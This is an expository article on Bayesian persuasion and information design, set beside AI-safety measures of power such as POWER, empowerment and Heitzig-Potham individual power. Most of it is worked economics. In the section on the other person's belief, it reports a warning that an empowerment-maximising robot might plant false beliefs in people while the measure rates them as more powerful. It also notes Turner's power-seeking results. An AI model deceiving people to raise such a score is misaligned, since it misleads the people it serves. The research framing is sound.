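# Bayesian persuasion and information design as measures of power over beliefs

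## Persuasion and the power measures that count options

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model in which one party, the sender, changes what another party, the receiver, does by choosing what the receiver will learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) set out the model in *Bayesian Persuasion*, taking preferences and initial beliefs as given and asking when one person can persuade another to change her action. Economists call the wider study of such choices information design. The model gives an exact value for the best result a sender can obtain. AI safety researchers have separate measures of power, which mostly count the outcomes or goals within an agent's reach and do not measure influence over beliefs. Whether the economists' value could be used to measure that influence is an open question.

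### Three ways to change what someone does

Someone selling a used car to a hesitant buyer can cut the price, which changes the buyer's incentives. She can fit a new gearbox, which changes the car itself. Or she can arrange for the buyer to learn something about the car as it is. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) names incentives and beliefs as the two primary ways of influencing people who act strategically. *Continuous-time persuasion by filtering* (2024) lists information alongside technologies and consumer preferences, and gives tobacco and pharmaceutical lobbyists as examples of people whose natural tool is information.

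Persuasion changes only what the receiver knows. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) describe an information designer who cannot change the rules of the game or force anyone's choice. Their lecture slides, *Static Information Design* (2016), contrast this with mechanism design, the older branch of economics that holds information fixed and designs the rules. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the persuasion model to formalize nudges, likewise holds the receiver's available actions and payoffs fixed and changes only his belief.

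### What a signal does to a belief

The state is the fact the receiver is unsure of, in this case whether the car is sound or faulty. His prior is the probabilities he assigns to the possible states before any information arrives. Suppose he and the seller both put the chance of a sound car at 0.4, and he gains 1 unit from buying a sound car and loses 1 from buying a faulty one. He then buys whenever he thinks the car is at least as likely to be sound as faulty. At the prior, buying has an expected gain of −0.2, so he does not buy.

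The seller now commissions an inspection that passes 90 percent of sound cars and 30 percent of faulty ones. Such a rule, which fixes in advance how likely each message is in each state, is a signal. She commits to it before she knows the result, and the buyer knows the pass rates. When the report comes he revises his prior by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

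Of 100 such cars, 40 are sound and 36 of those pass; 60 are faulty and 18 of those pass. After a pass, the buyer's revised probability that the car is sound, his posterior, is therefore 36/54, or two-thirds. After a fail it is 4/46, about 0.09. He buys after a pass and declines after a fail, so the seller, who would otherwise have sold nothing, makes a sale with probability 0.54.

The seller could also have used money, since a payment of 0.2 makes the uninformed buyer willing to take the car. Dughmi and colleagues prove more generally that, with high enough payments, a sender can get the receiver to follow any scheme of recommendations, however poor the advice. Payment and information are to some extent substitutes, so a measure of power based only on the sale does not show which one the seller used.

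### Three measures of power

The AI measures are built on a different model, the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent acting over time. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next situation given the present situation and the agent's action. (Researchers call the situations "states", a wider use of the word than the one above, since each describes the whole environment.) "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present situation and action, not on the path that led there. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every situation, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest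 value that any policy can reach from situation $s$.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat each reward function as a possible goal and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. Their measure, written POWER, averages the optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

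The subtraction removes the reward for the starting situation, which the agent cannot control, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each situation's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one situation forever then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move immediately to either of two situations and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

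Turner and colleagues use the measure to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In one of their examples, Pac-Man, an agent that dies can reach only the "game over" screen, so for most goals it does better to stay alive. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least half of the versions produced by reshuffling which situation gets which reward make it optimal to keep options open. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results from perfect optimisers to a wide range of decision procedures.

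POWER is calculated from the best possible policy, even if the reader doesn't know which policy that is. A reader who could buy the winning lottery ticket therefore has high POWER without knowing which ticket will win. Turner and colleagues also give a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Moving to a situation with more POWER is also not always optimal. In one small environment they describe, the choice is between a situation with POWER 3/4 and one with POWER 2/3, and moving to the one with POWER 3/4 is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

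Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does without goals. It treats the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions going in and later situations coming out, and asks how much information the channel can carry:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a)}\; I(A;S_n)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_n$ is the situation after the last of them, and $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one of the two reveals about the other. The maximum is taken over all ways of randomising the actions. When the actions fully determine the outcome, the result depends only on how many distinguishable situations the agent can bring about, so eight situations give $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of $n$ is arbitrary and that in some environments the result alternates as $n$ switches between even and odd.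 The original form also leaves out control over what happens before the final situation, though they accept that a version defined on whole trajectories might fix this.

A more recent measure brings goals back and applies to people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an objective that an AI system could pursue on behalf of humans without knowing what any of them actually wants. A goal $g$ is a set of situations in which the person would count it as attained. The person's capability for that goal, $C_h^{g}(s)$, is the probability of reaching it if they tried, discounted for delay. Individual power adds up the capabilities over all candidate goals:

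$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can choose any one of $k$ goals and be sure of attaining it has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With $\zeta=2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes each attainable with probability one half, gives $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

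Capability depends on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, which makes it different from empowerment. A robot that maximised human empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops at roughly $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one; for $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, that is about 19. In an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a simulated robot that did not know where a human wanted to go learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock the door in the human's way and then step aside. That is encouraging, but the simulation was a small grid with one human.

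### How goal attainment bounds empowerment

Both of the last two measures come out in bits, and it is tempting to treat them as interchangeable. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved in November 2026 how they relate. The link is a third quantity, goal revelation: the number of bits an observer learns about someone's goal by watching what happens. When no two goals can both be met, and the observer starts out thinking all of them equally likely,

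$$\text{floor set by individual power}\;\le\;\text{goal revelation}\;\le\;\text{empowerment}$$

The floor on empowerment rises with individual power, so a person who can reliably attain many separate goals must also have high empowerment. But high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain any goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. A robot can either leave the goals open, or block them and hand over a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. A robot maximising the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard, which gives 9 bits of empowerment and no chance of attaining any goal, over the open goals, which give about 3.7 bits and certain success.

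Optimizing for goal revelation is no safer. If the controls are rewired so that pursuing any goal achieves a different one, an observer who knows the wiring still learns just as much about the person's goal, but the person never gets what they want.

The guarantee in the upward direction depends on goals not overlapping, but Heitzig and Potham require only that every situation belong to some goal. Suppose that four goals all include the one ending that will occur whatever the person does. Ignoring discounting, the person then has 2 bits of individual power under the formula but zero empowerment. With overlapping goals, then, either measure can be high while the other is low.

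### The other person's belief

In this example, the car seller is the agent. Her world has two permanent endings, sold and unsold, and doing nothing leads to unsold. The table gives her score on each measure when she can only do nothing, when she can commission the inspection, when she can instead offer a manufacturer's rebate that happens to win over 54 percent of buyers, and when she can force the sale. POWER uses the same uniform rewards as before. Individual power uses $\zeta=2$, no discounting, and the two endings as the candidate goals.

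| What the seller can do | Chance of a sale | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Commission the inspection | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Offer the rebate | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Force the sale | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows must be identical because the buyer is part of the seller's environment. His whole response enters the transition function as one number, and all three formulas depend only on that number. Yet the buyer's belief moved from 0.4 to either two-thirds or 0.09 in the second row and didn't change in the third. The measures capture persuasion only as a change in outcomes, with no term for the change in belief that produced it.

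A modeller could reply by including the buyer's belief in the description of each situation. The scores would then depend directly on that belief, but only as they do on any other feature of the world. In the empowerment measure, a bit of control over what the buyer thinks would count the same as a bit of control over the switchboard.

Heitzig and Potham come closest to an exception, since their measure rests on a model of human behaviour, but that model is an input. In the 2025 version, each person's beliefs about other people are fixed parameters. In the 2026 version, the robot's past conduct can affect what people do, but only through the situation it has created. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another where true beliefs would make them less able to attain their goals. The deceived people would then score as more powerful on the measure.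 They suggest that penalising the difference between the false beliefs and the true ones could help.

Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Yet Turner's thesis opens with two scenarios, and one of them involves this kind of influence over people. In it, thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for human attention, as Facebook does now, until people have lost control of the future.

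The figure of 0.54 came from one inspection with a particular pair of pass rates, and other rates would have given the seller a different number. The highest number she could reach depends on the buyer's prior and on how sure he must be before he buys. These two inputs to the persuasion value do not appear in the transition function.

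## How the value of persuasion is calculated

The car seller could commission infinitely many different inspections, so she cannot find the best one by comparing them in turn. In their 2011 paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow replaced this search with a curve whose height at the prior is the best result any signal can give the sender. For the seller, that height is 0.8.

### The rules of the model

A sender and a receiver face a state $\omega$ from a finite set. They share a prior $\mu_0$ that gives every state a positive probability, and neither knows the true state at the start. The game then proceeds as follows.

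1. The sender chooses a signal, with $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ as the probability of message $s$ in state $\omega$.
2. The receiver sees which signal he has chosen, and then sees the message it produces.
3. She updates her prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action $a$ with the highest expected payoff for her. If two actions tie, she takes the one the sender prefers.
4. She gets $u(a,\omega)$ and the sender gets $v(a,\omega)$.

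The sender cannot change the receiver's payoffs. He also cannot distort or hide the message once it exists, though other models relax this assumption. But he can make the signal as informative as he likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this assumption is weaker than it looks, because $\omega$ can stand for the result of the most informative test available to him. Choosing a signal then means choosing how much to blur that result.

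The value of a signal is the sender's expected payoff from using it. The persuasion value is the highest value of any signal, and the persuasion gain is the persuasion value minus the sender's expected payoff if the receiver learned nothing.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome.

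Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. To win more convictions, the prosecutor needs her to convict some innocent people, even though she knows exactly how he designed the investigation. Suppose the investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for some share of the innocent ones.

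| Share of innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Judge's belief in guilt after that report | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full information) | 1 | 30% |
| 1/5 | 0.68 | 44% |
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 1/2 | 0.46 | 0% |
| 1 (no information) | 0.30 | 0% |

Each additional innocent person in the "guilty" group adds a conviction but weakens the report as evidence of guilt. When the group includes 3/7 of the innocent defendants, the report is just strong enough for the judge to convict. If the group includes more, the judge ignores the report.

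To see that no other investigation does better, let the report say "guilty" with probability $x$ for a guilty defendant and $y$ for an innocent one. The judge convicts on that report only if

$$\frac{0.3x}{0.3x+0.7y}\ge 0.5,\qquad\text{that is, } 0.7y\le 0.3x.$$

The chance of a conviction is then $0.3x+0.7y\le 0.6x\le 0.6$, and it reaches 0.6 only when $x=1$ and $y=3/7$. Adding more kinds of report would not raise this limit, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, and only 30 in every 100 defendants are. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

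The same arithmetic gives the seller's best inspection, which passes all 40 of the sound cars in every 100 and 40 of the 60 faulty ones. After a pass, the buyer believes the car is sound with probability exactly one-half, and he buys 80 percent of the time. The inspection that gave her 0.54 failed too many cars of both kinds.

### Bayes plausibility

This direct method gets messy when there are more states and actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow simplify the problem by working with posteriors instead of signals. Any signal leads the receiver to a set of possible posteriors, with posterior $\mu_s$ arising with some probability $\tau_s$. They call such a distribution Bayes plausible if its average is the prior:

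$$\sum_s \tau_s\,\mu_s=\mu_0 .$$

The prosecutor's best signal gives posteriors of 0 and 0.5 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and $0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3$.

Every signal meets this condition. The probability that the state is $\omega$ and the message is $s$ equals both $\tau_s\mu_s(\omega)$ and $\mu_0(\omega)\pi(s\mid\omega)$. The second expression sums to $\mu_0(\omega)$ over all messages, because the message probabilities in each state add to 1, so the first must also sum to $\mu_0(\omega)$.

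The converse matters more: any posteriors that average to the prior are within the sender's reach. Take a list of posteriors $\mu_s$ with weights $\tau_s$ that meets the condition, and define

$$\pi(s\mid\omega)=\frac{\tau_s\,\mu_s(\omega)}{\mu_0(\omega)} .$$

- These are proper probabilities. None is negative, and for each state they add to 1, because $\sum_s\tau_s\mu_s(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)$.
- Message $s$ arrives with total probability $\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\pi(s\mid\omega)=\tau_s\sum_\omega\mu_s(\omega)=\tau_s$, as intended.
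- After message $s$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior $\mu_0(\omega)\pi(s\mid\omega)/\tau_s=\mu_s(\omega)$, also as intended.

So Bayes plausibility is the only limit on the posteriors. The sender cannot move a rational receiver's belief in his favor on average, but he can choose how the posteriors spread around the prior. Putting the prosecutor's two posteriors into the formula recovers his signal. The probability of a "guilty" report is $0.6\times0.5/0.3=1$ for a guilty defendant and $0.6\times0.5/0.7=3/7$ for an innocent one.

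The sender also never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If several messages lead her to the same action, he can merge them into one message recommending that action. The action was her best choice after each of the original messages, so it is still her best choice when she knows only that one of them would have been sent.

### The concave closure

Let $\hat v(\mu)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, $\mu$ is the probability of guilt, and $\hat v(\mu)$ is 0 when $\mu < 0.5$ and 1 when $\mu \geq 0.5$. A signal's value is the average of $\hat v$ over the posteriors it produces, $\sum_s\tau_s\hat v(\mu_s)$.

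With two states, this average can be read off the graph of $\hat v$. A straight line joins the points on the graph at two posteriors, one on each side of the prior. The line's height at the prior is the value of the signal that produces those posteriors. For full information, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3. For the best signal, the line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior is 0.6.

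The concave closure $V$ gives the greatest height that such lines can reach at each prior. It is the lowest concave function that lies nowhere below $\hat v$, and it looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Its height at the prior is the persuasion value:

$$V(\mu_0)=\max\Big\{\sum_s\tau_s\,\hat v(\mu_s)\;:\;\sum_s\tau_s\,\mu_s=\mu_0\Big\}.$$

No signal can do better than $V(\mu_0)$, because

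$$\sum_s\tau_s\hat v(\mu_s)\;\le\;\sum_s\tau_sV(\mu_s)\;\le\;V\Big(\sum_s\tau_s\mu_s\Big)=V(\mu_0).$$

The first inequality holds because $V$ is nowhere below $\hat v$, and the second because $V$ is concave. Some signal also achieves $V(\mu_0)$, because the point $(\mu_0, V(\mu_0))$ is a weighted average of points on the graph of $\hat v$. The sender can build the signal from the posteriors and weights in that average.

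The last step relies on the rule that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor. Without it, the prosecutor could get the conviction rate as close to 60 percent as he liked but could not reach it. For instance, if the investigation reported 42 percent of innocent defendants as "guilty", the judge's belief in guilt after a "guilty" report would be about 0.505, and she would convict 59.4 percent of all defendants.

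In the example, the concave closure is

$$V(\mu)=\begin{cases}2\mu & \text{if }\mu\le 0.5\\ 1 & \text{if }\mu>0.5.\end{cases}$$

If the judge instead needed a probability of guilt of at least $t$, the closure would be $\mu/t$ up to $t$ and 1 after that. The persuasion gain can fall even as the value rises. With a threshold of 0.5, the prosecutor's gain is 0.98 at a prior of 0.49 but zero at a prior of 0.5, because the judge then convicts without hearing any evidence. At a prior of 0.3, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the prosecutor's value from 0.6 to 1 and reduces his gain from 0.6 to 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that bringing the receiver's preferences closer to the sender's never lowers the value, though it can lower the gain. Anyone using the model to measure power therefore has to decide whether to report the value or the gain.

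Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, solved a case with three actions, in which the closure may lie entirely above the payoff from one of them. Suppose the judge can also convict on a lesser charge, and does so when her belief in guilt is at least 0.4 but below 0.8. From 0.8 upward, she convicts on the full charge, which is worth 1 to the prosecutor. The prior is 0.6. The line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 1) has a height of 0.5 at a belief of 0.4. If the lesser charge is worth 0.3 to the prosecutor, that step lies below the line, so his best signal produces posteriors of 0 and 0.8, for a value of 0.75. A quarter of defendants then go free, although without an investigation the judge would have convicted them all on the lesser charge. If the lesser charge is worth 0.7, the closure bends at 0.4. His best signal then produces posteriors of 0.4 and 0.8 equally often, for a value of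 0.85, and nobody goes free.

If a straight line lies nowhere below $\hat v$, its height at the prior is an upper bound on the value of every signal, so a signal that reaches this bound is optimal. For the prosecutor, the line $2\mu$ gives a bound of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) interprets the heights of such a line at the two certain beliefs, 0 and 1, as prices for the states. Here a guilty defendant is worth two convictions to the prosecutor and an innocent one is worth none, so 30 guilty defendants in every 100 are worth 60 convictions. The paper also shows that an optimal signal uses only posteriors at which the line touches $\hat v$. The line $2\mu$ touches the prosecutor's step only at 0 and 0.5, so an optimal signal can use only those two posteriors.

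With more than three states, the graph can't be drawn, but there is a shortcut when the state is a number and the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver expects that number to be. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that one can plot his payoff against her expectation and use the concave closure of that curve to determine correctly whether persuasion helps. However, the height of this closure can overstate the value. Suppose that the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the sender's payoff is the square of the receiver's expectation. The closure has a height of 1 everywhere, but the true value is 2/3. To get 1 for certain, the sender would have to leave the receiver always sure that the state is −1 or always sure that it is 1, which is impossible because the state is 0 a third of the time.

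Calculating the exact value requires knowing which distributions of the receiver's expectation are feasible. Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2026), in *The Extreme Points of Mean-Preserving Contractions*, trace the answer to work by Blackwell in 1953 and Strassen in 1965: if the receiver starts with only the prior, the feasible distributions are those that have the same mean as the state and are less variable than it. If she already has information of her own, her final expectations must also vary at least as much as her initial ones. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, proves that for a continuous state these two limits are sufficient only when she knows which interval contains the state and nothing more. For example, if something she saw rules out every state above 10, no message can raise her expectation above 10, but a distribution that requires this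 may still satisfy both limits.

### Why the judge ends up indifferent

When the judge acquits under the prosecutor's best signal, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If some of the people she acquitted were guilty, the prosecutor could redesign the investigation to report them as "guilty", which would add convictions and make that report more convincing. If she strictly preferred to convict after a "guilty" report, he could add a few more innocent people to that group without changing her verdict. Her verdict is correct in 70 percent of cases, the same as with no investigation.

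Kamenica and Gentzkow extend both results beyond the courtroom. If an optimal signal ever leads the receiver to take the action that is worst for the sender in every state, she is certain that the action is right for her. When the sender benefits from persuasion and the receiver has finitely many actions, any posterior produced by an optimal signal that rules out no state leaves her indifferent between two actions, except in coincidental cases that a slight change in the sender's payoffs would remove. They apply this to a firm that lets customers try its product. The best trial separates customers who are sure the product is wrong for them from customers who are only just willing to buy. A car salesman may therefore benefit from saying that some people should not buy a particular car, because this makes him more credible with everyone else.

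Exact indifference depends on the sender knowing what the receiver will do at every belief. If the receiver has private information, the sender can only estimate how likely she is to act at a given belief. The sharp step in $\hat v$ then becomes a smooth slope, and the best signal may leave her with a strict preference. The value is still the height of the concave closure of this smoother curve.

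### When silence or full disclosure is best

The sender benefits from persuasion exactly when $V(\mu_0)>\hat v(\mu_0)$, which depends on the curvature of $\hat v$. If $\hat v$ is concave, any line joining two of its points lies on or below the curve, so spreading out the receiver's beliefs can't help and saying nothing is best. If $\hat v$ is convex, such lines lie on or above the curve, so full disclosure is best because it spreads beliefs as far apart as possible. The prosecutor's $\hat v$ is a step function, which is neither concave nor convex, and his best strategy depends on the prior. He should reveal part of the truth if the prior is below 0.5 and say nothing if it is 0.5 or higher.

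A persuader gains nothing from controlling information if his expected payoff is a straight-line function of the audience's belief. Brocas and Carrillo give the example of a chairman who wants a committee to hire a candidate regardless of the candidate's quality. Controlling the discussion gets the chairman nothing if the probability that the committee votes for the candidate rises in proportion to the quality that discussion reveals, but it does help him if the committee always agrees above some threshold of quality.

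Kamenica and Gentzkow also have a test that needs no graph. It checks whether there is any belief that the sender, if he privately held it, would rather share with the receiver than let her act on the prior. If no such belief exists, persuasion cannot help him. If one exists and the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior, persuasion always helps, because the sender can split the prior into the belief he would share and another very close to the prior. He loses nothing at the nearby belief, since she still takes her default action there. When the receiver has finitely many actions, she has a strict preference at almost every prior, so persuasion nearly always helps when there is a belief the sender would share. With many actions, however, the gain may be tiny.

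Their lobbying example shows how curvature can make the best signal all or nothing. A politician wants to choose the policy $a$ closest to the socially best policy $\omega$, which lies between 0 and 1. A lobbyist wants her to choose $\alpha\omega+(1-\alpha)\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ is an extreme policy above 1 and $\alpha$ measures how much he cares about the facts. Both lose the square of the distance from the policy they want. The politician picks her expectation of $\omega$, and after dropping every term whose average no signal can change, the lobbyist's payoff is

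$$(2\alpha-1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\omega]\big)^2 .$$

A more informative study spreads out her expectation and so raises the average of its square. The lobbyist should therefore fund a study that reveals everything if $\alpha$ is above 1/2, and no study if it is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every study is worth the same to him. His choice doesn't depend on how extreme $\omega^*$ is, because the loss it causes him is the same for every study. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that, if such studies do benefit the lobbyists, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterward, or the payoffs may differ from those in this simple case.

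Convexity is more than full disclosure needs. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive the exact condition. Write $\delta_\omega$ for the belief that $\omega$ is certain. Full disclosure is optimal if and only if

$$\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\,\hat v(\delta_\omega)\;\ge\;\hat v(\mu)\quad\text{for every belief }\mu .$$

With two states, this means that the line joining the two ends of the graph is never below the graph. The condition does not depend on the prior, so full disclosure is optimal either at every prior that leaves all the states possible or at none. For the prosecutor it is optimal at none, because at a belief of 0.5 his payoff is 1 and the line's height is only 0.5.

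Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, find the same pattern in a firm that decides how much to reveal about an employee's potential. Better feedback helps the manager choose a suitable project. But it can also increase the disagreement between manager and employee, making it harder for the manager to trust what the employee then says about the project. Full disclosure is best, whatever the prior, when their disagreement is small enough or large enough. Otherwise, the firm may do better to reveal only part of what it knows. When high potential is rare, the best partial feedback can identify some employees as certainly low-potential, much as the prosecutor's investigation clears some defendants completely. When high potential is common, it can instead identify some employees as certainly high-potential.

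### Arms control and earlier mathematics

Much of this mathematics comes from reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. According to Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, their main worry was that the United States would reveal its secret information by acting on it, which could be disastrous in the long run. The reports were hard to get hold of until MIT Press published them in 1995 as a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In a review of the book, Sorin recalls finding references to the reports in 1978 and being able to read them only because a colleague gave him copies.

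In Aumann and Maschler's basic model, two opponents repeatedly play the same game. Only one of them knows which of several possible games it is, and the other tries to work this out from the informed player's moves. Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) gives an example with two equally likely games, a and b. If the informed player lets his moves reveal which game it is, or if he ignores what he knows, he can guarantee no more than 0 per round in the long run. He does better by choosing one of his two moves at random at the start and repeating it forever, picking "top" with probability 3/4 in game a and 1/4 in game b. His opponent's belief in game a then moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, and the informed player guarantees 1 per round.

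That value of 1 is the height of a concave closure. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of such a game is the concave closure of what the informed player could get by never using his information. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) show that the same formula gives what he can guarantee for any payoff that depends only on long-run play. He still needs to release information only once, at the start. Aumann and Maschler also proved the converse half of Bayes plausibility, as the splitting lemma. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) describes the lemma as formalizing how far an informed player can "manipulate" an uninformed player's belief with a public announcement.

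Kamenica and Gentzkow call the persuasion problem and the repeated game mathematically analogous, partly because Nash equilibria "implicitly allow for commitment". Forges disputes this. In the repeated game, the informed player already knows the state when he makes his first move, and nothing binds him to a signaling rule. Proving that he cannot get more than the concave closure is also much harder than in the persuasion model, and in a short game he sometimes can get more. In one of Forges's examples, he gets 1 if they play once and 1/2 per round if they play forever, because in a single round his opponent has no time to learn from his move. In the persuasion model, the receiver always sees the message before she acts, so the sender cannot get more than the closure even when she acts only once.

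Brocas and Carrillo, who published their paper in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*, came closer to the persuasion model, though with only two states. Their leader does not design a signal in advance. He gathers free evidence one piece at a time, everyone sees each piece as it arrives, and he decides when to stop. Starting from belief $p$, the probability of reaching a higher belief $p_H$ before a lower belief $p_L$ is

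$$\frac{p-p_L}{p_H-p_L}.$$

Suppose the judge's initial belief in guilt is $p=0.3$, and the prosecutor stops questioning when that belief reaches $p_H=0.5$ or when the judge is practically sure of innocence, with $p_L$ close to 0. The formula gives a 0.6 probability of conviction. Brocas and Carrillo's matching formula for an innocent defendant gives 3/7. If each piece of evidence is small, its strength does not matter, since stronger evidence moves the judge to one of the two beliefs sooner without changing the odds between them. With two states and free evidence, the prosecutor therefore gains as much from controlling when the questioning stops as from designing the whole investigation.

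## Measuring influence without fixing the persuader's goal

The persuasion value of 0.6 is for a prosecutor who wants convictions. A defense lawyer with the same control over the investigation would gain nothing from it, because the judge already acquits everyone. A reformer who wanted only correct verdicts would reveal the whole truth and raise the share of correct verdicts from 70 to 100 percent. All three have the same control over what the judge learns, so a measure of power over her beliefs should give them the same score. POWER averages an agent's best achievable value over many goals so that it doesn't depend on any single one, and a measure of persuasion can do the same.

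In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) first ask what behavior could arise from all the information a receiver might get, and then which of those outcomes a sender with a given goal would choose. They emphasize that the first question is useful even when nobody is designing the information, because an analyst can use it to work out how people might behave under many different kinds of information.

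### The judge's outcome set

*The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) defines an outcome as a joint probability distribution over actions and states. For the judge, an outcome consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of verdict and truth. Because 30 percent of defendants are guilty, two of these probabilities determine the other two. Let $x$ be the probability that a defendant is guilty and the judge convicts, and $y$ the probability that he is innocent and she convicts. Then the probability that he is guilty and she acquits is $0.3-x$, and the probability that he is innocent and she acquits is $0.7-y$.

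Suppose the investigation produces only a recommended verdict. The judge knows how likely each recommendation is in each state, and she follows a recommendation only if no other verdict would serve her better. Economists call this condition obedience.

- If the recommendation is to convict, following it is right with probability $x$ and wrong with probability $y$. She obeys if $x\ge y$.
- If the recommendation is to acquit, following it is right with probability $0.7-y$ and wrong with probability $0.3-x$. She obeys if $0.7-y\ge 0.3-x$.

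The condition for acquittal holds whenever the condition for conviction does. The outcome set, which contains everything that information alone can lead the judge to do, is therefore

$$0\le y\le x\le 0.3 .$$

On a graph this is a triangle. Its corners are the results of no information at (0, 0), full information at (0.3, 0), and the prosecutor's best signal at (0.3, 0.3).

The same construction works for any finite set of states and actions. Write $\pi(a,\omega)$ for the probability that the state is $\omega$ and the receiver takes action $a$. An outcome belongs to the set if it respects the prior and if no action $b$ beats the recommended action $a$:

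$$\sum_a\pi(a,\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)\ \text{ for every }\omega,\qquad \sum_\omega\pi(a,\omega)\big[u(a,\omega)-u(b,\omega)\big]\ge 0\ \text{ for every }a,b .$$

Bergemann and Morris call an outcome that meets these conditions a Bayes correlated equilibrium. With one receiver, it is enough to consider recommendations, since the sender can merge all the messages that lead to the same action. He can also achieve any Bayes correlated equilibrium by using the recommendations themselves as his signal. With several receivers, a set of recommendations may also support other patterns of behavior that the sender likes less. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that recommendations are sufficient in every such problem only if the sender assumes that the receivers will settle on the pattern he prefers.

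All of these conditions are linear. In 1982, Roger Myerson used obedience to reduce a general problem of managing an agent to a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends his approach to a model that includes information design, contracts, and games in which one side commits to its strategy first. Researchers can therefore use the same tools to study persuading, paying and committing to a threat.

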